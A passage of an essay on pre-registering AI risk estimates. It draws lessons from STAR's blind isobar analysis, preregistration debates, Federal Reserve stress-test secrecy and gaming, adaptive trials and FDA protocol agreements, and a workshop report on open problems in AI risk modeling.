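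Five groups analysed about 3.8 billion collisions, and the best measurements were precise to 0.4 per cent. The ratios were at or below 1, so STAR announced in 2021 that it had found no effect by its planned criteria. Evan Finch, one of the search's leaders, said in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Results from Search for 'Chiral Magnetic Effect' at RHIC* that the experiment would have detected even a modestly strong signal.

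But a ratio clearly below 1 was odd, because the ratio should have been 1 if the effect didn't exist and the ordinary causes were equal. One group's formula, applied as planned, would have implied that the effect caused a negative share of the charge separation, which makes no physical sense.

The main reason was that ruthenium collisions produced about 4.4 per cent more particles. STAR's measure is an average over pairs of particles, and the ordinary separation gets diluted as the number of particles grows. With no effect at all, the expected ratio was therefore roughly

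1 ÷ 1.044 = 0.958

The plan relied on simulations in which the two kinds of collision produced almost the same number of particles, except when the nuclei hit nearly head-on. Those simulations assumed that ruthenium was the slightly larger nucleus. It now seems to be the smaller one, as some theorists had already calculated in 2018.

Somebody could have caught the problem before they knew the result. At the start of the last step, a separate team counted the particles in each kind of collision before anyone measured the charge separation. But the plan had no rule for what to do if the counts differed.

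STAR published the blind result unaltered and put the correction in a separate section on work done after unblinding. It explained that the new baseline was not in the plan and so could not count as part of the blind analysis. It handled a smaller problem the same way. During the second step, the analysts noticed that their automatic check for bad runs might be too lenient. They kept the frozen check for the blind result, ran a stricter one afterwards and treated the difference as an extra uncertainty.

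The corrected baseline was still incomplete. Feng (2022), writing for STAR in *Estimate of a nonflow baseline for the chiral magnetic effect*, explains that particles can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the overall shape of the collision, which shifts the expected ratio again. Theorists including Dmitri Kharzeev, who had first predicted the effect, reanalysed the published data in *Implications of the isobar run results for chiral magnetic effect* (2022) and found them consistent with some signal. STAR's follow-up, *Upper limit on the chiral magnetic effect in isobar collisions* (2024), found that a fuller baseline explained the measured ratio without any chiral magnetic effect.

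| Analysis | Ratio expected with no effect | Planned before unblinding? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR's blind analysis, 2021 | 1 | Yes | No effect by the planned criteria |
| STAR's first correction, 2021 | About 0.96 | No | No clear effect |
| Theorists' reanalysis, 2022 | Corrected for particle numbers | No | Consistent with some effect |
| STAR's follow-up, 2024 | Also corrected for other correlations | No | Effect causes at most 10 per cent of the charge separation (95 per cent confidence) |

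Kharzeev had an obvious interest in the answer, although he told Brookhaven before he knew the result that he wouldn't be disappointed if no signal appeared. Readers can see which choices came after unblinding and how much the conclusion depends on them, so they don't need to judge his motives. An AI company could report a flawed risk estimate in the same way, giving the registered number first and then each correction.

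One of STAR's criteria also remained valid despite the mistake. It compared two ratios, and it didn't depend on the particle counts being equal because extra particles dilute the comparison measure too. It showed no effect either. A plan with this kind of control is less likely to fail when one of its assumptions is wrong.

### When the theory is poor

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) make a broader objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* A statistical test provides evidence about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction being tested. If the theory is vague, researchers have to guess what it predicts, and registering the guess doesn't improve it. They may also come to treat registration as a sign of quality and spend less effort on the theory.

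Fixing the wrong method in advance is a serious problem for AI risk estimates, because nobody has tested the formulas in the published risk models against actual catastrophes. A company could register such a model, follow it faithfully and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

Szollosi and colleagues were responding to *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (2019), in which Nosek, Beck and colleagues expect less of preregistration. Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue that a plan lets readers tell a prediction from an explanation devised afterwards, and that researchers can depart from the plan as long as they disclose the change.

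Both positions are right because they concern different things. Registration can't turn a poor risk model into a good one, but it can stop a company from choosing the direction of the error, provided the company didn't choose it when writing the plan. STAR's wrong baseline made the effect harder to find, whereas a physicist hoping for a discovery would have picked one that made it easier. Unlike a psychologist, a regulator who has to decide about a release can't wait for a good theory.

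Blinding can also let analysts learn more before they fix their method than they could by writing a plan before anyone has seen the data. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) compared the two approaches in an experiment in which 120 teams analysed the same data on religion and well-being. Sixty-one teams registered a plan, and 59 developed their analysis on an altered version of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, presumably because they had already seen the data's oddities. Blinding didn't save time, though, and it wouldn't have helped STAR, because STAR's blinding hid the difference that mattered.

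### A known method can be gamed

A bank that knows exactly how a regulator will calculate its risk can change the result without changing its actual risk. The US Federal Reserve gave this as a reason for keeping parts of its stress tests secret. Each year the Fed calculates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the losses help determine how much capital they need. The banks supply data on their loans and other assets, and the Fed runs its own models. For years it published the scenarios and general descriptions of the models, but not enough detail for a bank to reproduce its result.

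Suppose the Fed's model treats two kinds of property loan as equally risky, although one kind defaults more often and pays more interest. A bank that knew this could switch to the riskier loans and earn more without needing more capital. Other banks would do the same, so they would all lose money if those loans failed. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models and stop developing their own, in which case nobody would notice what its models missed.

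Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that guarantee much of America's mortgage debt, were once subject to a stress test whose model was public. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) examined it in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. The regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. The test badly underestimated the companies' losses, and the government had to take them over in 2008. The test would have failed even if neither company had tried to exploit it, so this is better evidence of the danger of leaving a model unchanged than of the danger of gaming.

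The case for disclosure is that banks can't challenge errors they can't see. They also have trouble planning when their capital requirement jumps between years for no obvious reason. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the tests, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency and a say in the rules. In 2025 it proposed publishing its models and averaging results over two years. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1.

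The Fed will now invite comments every year on its scenarios and important changes to its models. The averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to criticise. According to 凤凰网's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a Chinese news report on the vote, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the pressure group Better Markets, wants the Fed to use the tests to look for weaknesses instead of using them to set capital requirements.

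Nobody can yet know whether Barr is right, because banks haven't had time to adapt. His concern is reasonable, though, because even if total requirements stay the same on the day the rules change, banks can spend the following years moving into risks that the published models underestimate.

The Fed has some protections besides secrecy. The test uses the assets a bank held on a set date, and the Fed has traditionally published the scenario only after that date, so banks couldn't rearrange their assets to suit the scenario. Under the new rules, banks with large trading businesses will also face two sudden market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

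AI regulators could borrow both ideas. A company would first hand over a finished system. The regulator would then draw test tasks at random from a large secret pool and count the worse of two test results. The formula and the expert table could still be public. But if the company runs the whole assessment itself, it has to know the method, so secrecy can't protect anything.

### Changes written in beforehand

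Medicine has rules for changing a plan partway through a trial. In an adaptive trial, the protocol specifies in advance which results will lead to which changes. The researchers might stop early if a drug is clearly working, drop a dose that isn't working, or recruit more patients if the results vary more than expected.

These rules prevent researchers from checking the results repeatedly until they like the answer. If they test a useless drug at the 5 per cent level halfway through and again at the end, their chance of a false positive is about 8 per cent. With five evenly spaced looks, it is about 14 per cent. Researchers who look twice can bring the chance back to 5 per cent by testing at about the 2.9 per cent level each time. Usually an independent committee, not the company, sees the interim results.

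An AI company could write similar rules for foreseeable surprises other than benchmarks that become too easy. For example, if the baseline number of attacks differs from the registered figure by more than 10 per cent, an outsider would recalculate the estimate with both figures. STAR could have used a rule like this for its particle counts. A plan also needs a way to handle surprises that nobody foresaw.

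Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s special protocol assessment, a company can ask the agency to review the design of an important trial before it starts. If they agree in writing, the FDA normally can't object to that design later. But it can withdraw from the agreement if a senior official finds that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, has come up since the trial began.

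The FDA used this clause against Amarin, which makes a purified fish oil. In 2009 the FDA and Amarin agreed on a trial in people taking statins, with the level of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, as the primary outcome. The drug lowered triglycerides as planned. But in large trials of other drugs, lowering triglycerides did not reliably reduce heart attacks, and in 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. Amarin then had to wait for a bigger trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In 2018 that trial found about 25 per cent fewer of these events among people taking the drug, and the FDA approved the wider use the following year.

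The FDA could defend its decision even though the drug turned out to work, because new evidence had undermined its earlier acceptance of triglycerides as a stand-in for heart disease. AI benchmarks are stand-ins too. If criminals began causing serious damage with a system that had scored low on a registered test, a regulator should be able to stop relying on the test, even if the company had followed its plan.

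The clause is a reasonable model because it requires new evidence and leaves the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the drug. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have needed to cite something it had learned since adopting its security standard in order to narrow that standard before releasing Claude Opus 4.

When a method changes, running the old and new versions side by side shows how much the change matters. The Dutch ministry did this for 59 companies before it replaced its program. For AI, it would also help to run both versions on earlier systems. Suppose a new method lowers the estimate for a company's next system from $60 million to $40 million, and the limit is $50 million. If it also lowers the estimates for the last five systems by about a third, the old method may have been too pessimistic. If it lowers only the estimate for the system awaiting release, somebody should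 find out why, and the higher estimate should count until they do.

### Keeping AI risk models up to date

AI makes this harder because both the systems and the attackers change quickly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what AI risk models still lack. Most current models describe one likely attack against defenders who don't react, but real defenders install new protections and real attackers change tactics, sometimes within a single attack. A model could include these reactions, but it would need many more values that nobody has measured.

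Another weakness is that most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all attackers can complete each one. If the steps are independent, only about 3 per cent of attackers complete all five. If the same half can complete every step, 50 per cent do. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so assuming independence can make the estimate far too low. The connections are hard to measure, since a model with ten values has 45 pairs that might be related.

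A scenario missing from the list also adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Jackson and colleagues therefore think many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is still useful when it is above the limit, since adding the missing scenarios could only raise the estimate. But an estimate below the limit doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. A registered plan could reserve part of the limit for unlisted scenarios, although the size of that reserve would be another guess.

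Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but most wanted new evidence to prompt updates, in addition to any fixed schedule. They suggested that an update might follow the release of a much more capable system, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of an important assumption. Someone would need to keep a list of the assumptions behind each value, with the evidence for them, and watch for signs that one no longer holds.

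This is sensible, but it gives a company a chance to tune the method. When the update falls due, the company will be waiting to release a much more capable system, and its staff may already know the test results. One solution would be to immediately apply changes that raise the estimate and hold back changes that lower it until the next system, unless an independent body approves them sooner. Estimates would then tend to be somewhat too high, and a company might sometimes have to delay a system that was safe. American regulators accept a similar trade-off when they use cautious default assumptions about toxic chemicals.

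### Several models instead of one

Participants largely agreed that the field will need several risk models. A model that shows clearly whether a system has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would help most. People can also compare models built on different assumptions, which gives them more confidence in the result if the models agree and shows which assumptions matter if they don't. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models in this way.

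Agreement between models is less reassuring when they share an assumption. STAR's five groups checked that their separate programs gave identical numbers on the same data, but they had all planned around the same baseline. AI risk models that all rely on one panel of experts, or all assume independent steps, could likewise agree closely and all be wrong. A company running several models could also give most weight to the lowest risk estimate, unless the plan fixes how to combine the estimates.

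Jackson and colleagues point out that a system built around pre-registered thresholds will probably need simpler, more repeatable models and clearer procedures than one meant for exploring risks. The single Dutch program for chemical sites was repeatable, but it also meant that everyone could share the same error.

A regulator could therefore use a simple registered model to decide about releases, and more complicated ones to look for signs that the simple one is failing. If the complicated models repeatedly gave much higher estimates, that would prompt a review. Their estimates wouldn't replace the registered one during a decision, because a company could then argue for whichever model suited it.

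These are informed opinions from a small group, and some of the people who wrote the report also helped develop the risk models it discusses. Nobody has yet tested whether making updates in response to evidence, or using several models together, makes AI risk estimates more accurate.

### Who should approve a change

Some workshop participants wanted AI developers to build at least the basic risk models, since developers know their systems best, and wanted outsiders to check and challenge those models. The workshop report also warns against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit it, and lists random assignment of evaluators as an idea worth studying. The pollution audits in Gujarat are a good reason to take random assignment seriously.

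When a model's estimate determines whether a company may release a system, this division gives the company too much influence. The company could draft the scenarios and supply data, but a regulator or independent institute should choose the final method, as RIVM and the ministry do for Dutch chemical sites. The same body should approve deviations. It could ask its experts whether a correction is justified before telling them the current estimate or how close it is to the limit. The experts could often guess whether the correction would raise or lower the estimate, but not whether it would change the release decision.

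A public body can also have reasons to prefer a low number. Some participants liked the idea of a central organisation that would combine independent risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. But Jackson and colleagues note that the climate panel needs consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of climate change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies and from countries competing to lead in AI. Publishing each deviation from the fixed method, with the estimates before and after it, would at least let outsiders see whether the approved changes mostly lowered the estimate.

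The workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving specific scenarios and values only to trusted technical bodies, to keep sensitive details from attackers. That would also make a test harder to game, but fewer people could find mistakes in it. Participants already doubted that the few people working on risk models and AI evaluations could keep up with new risks.
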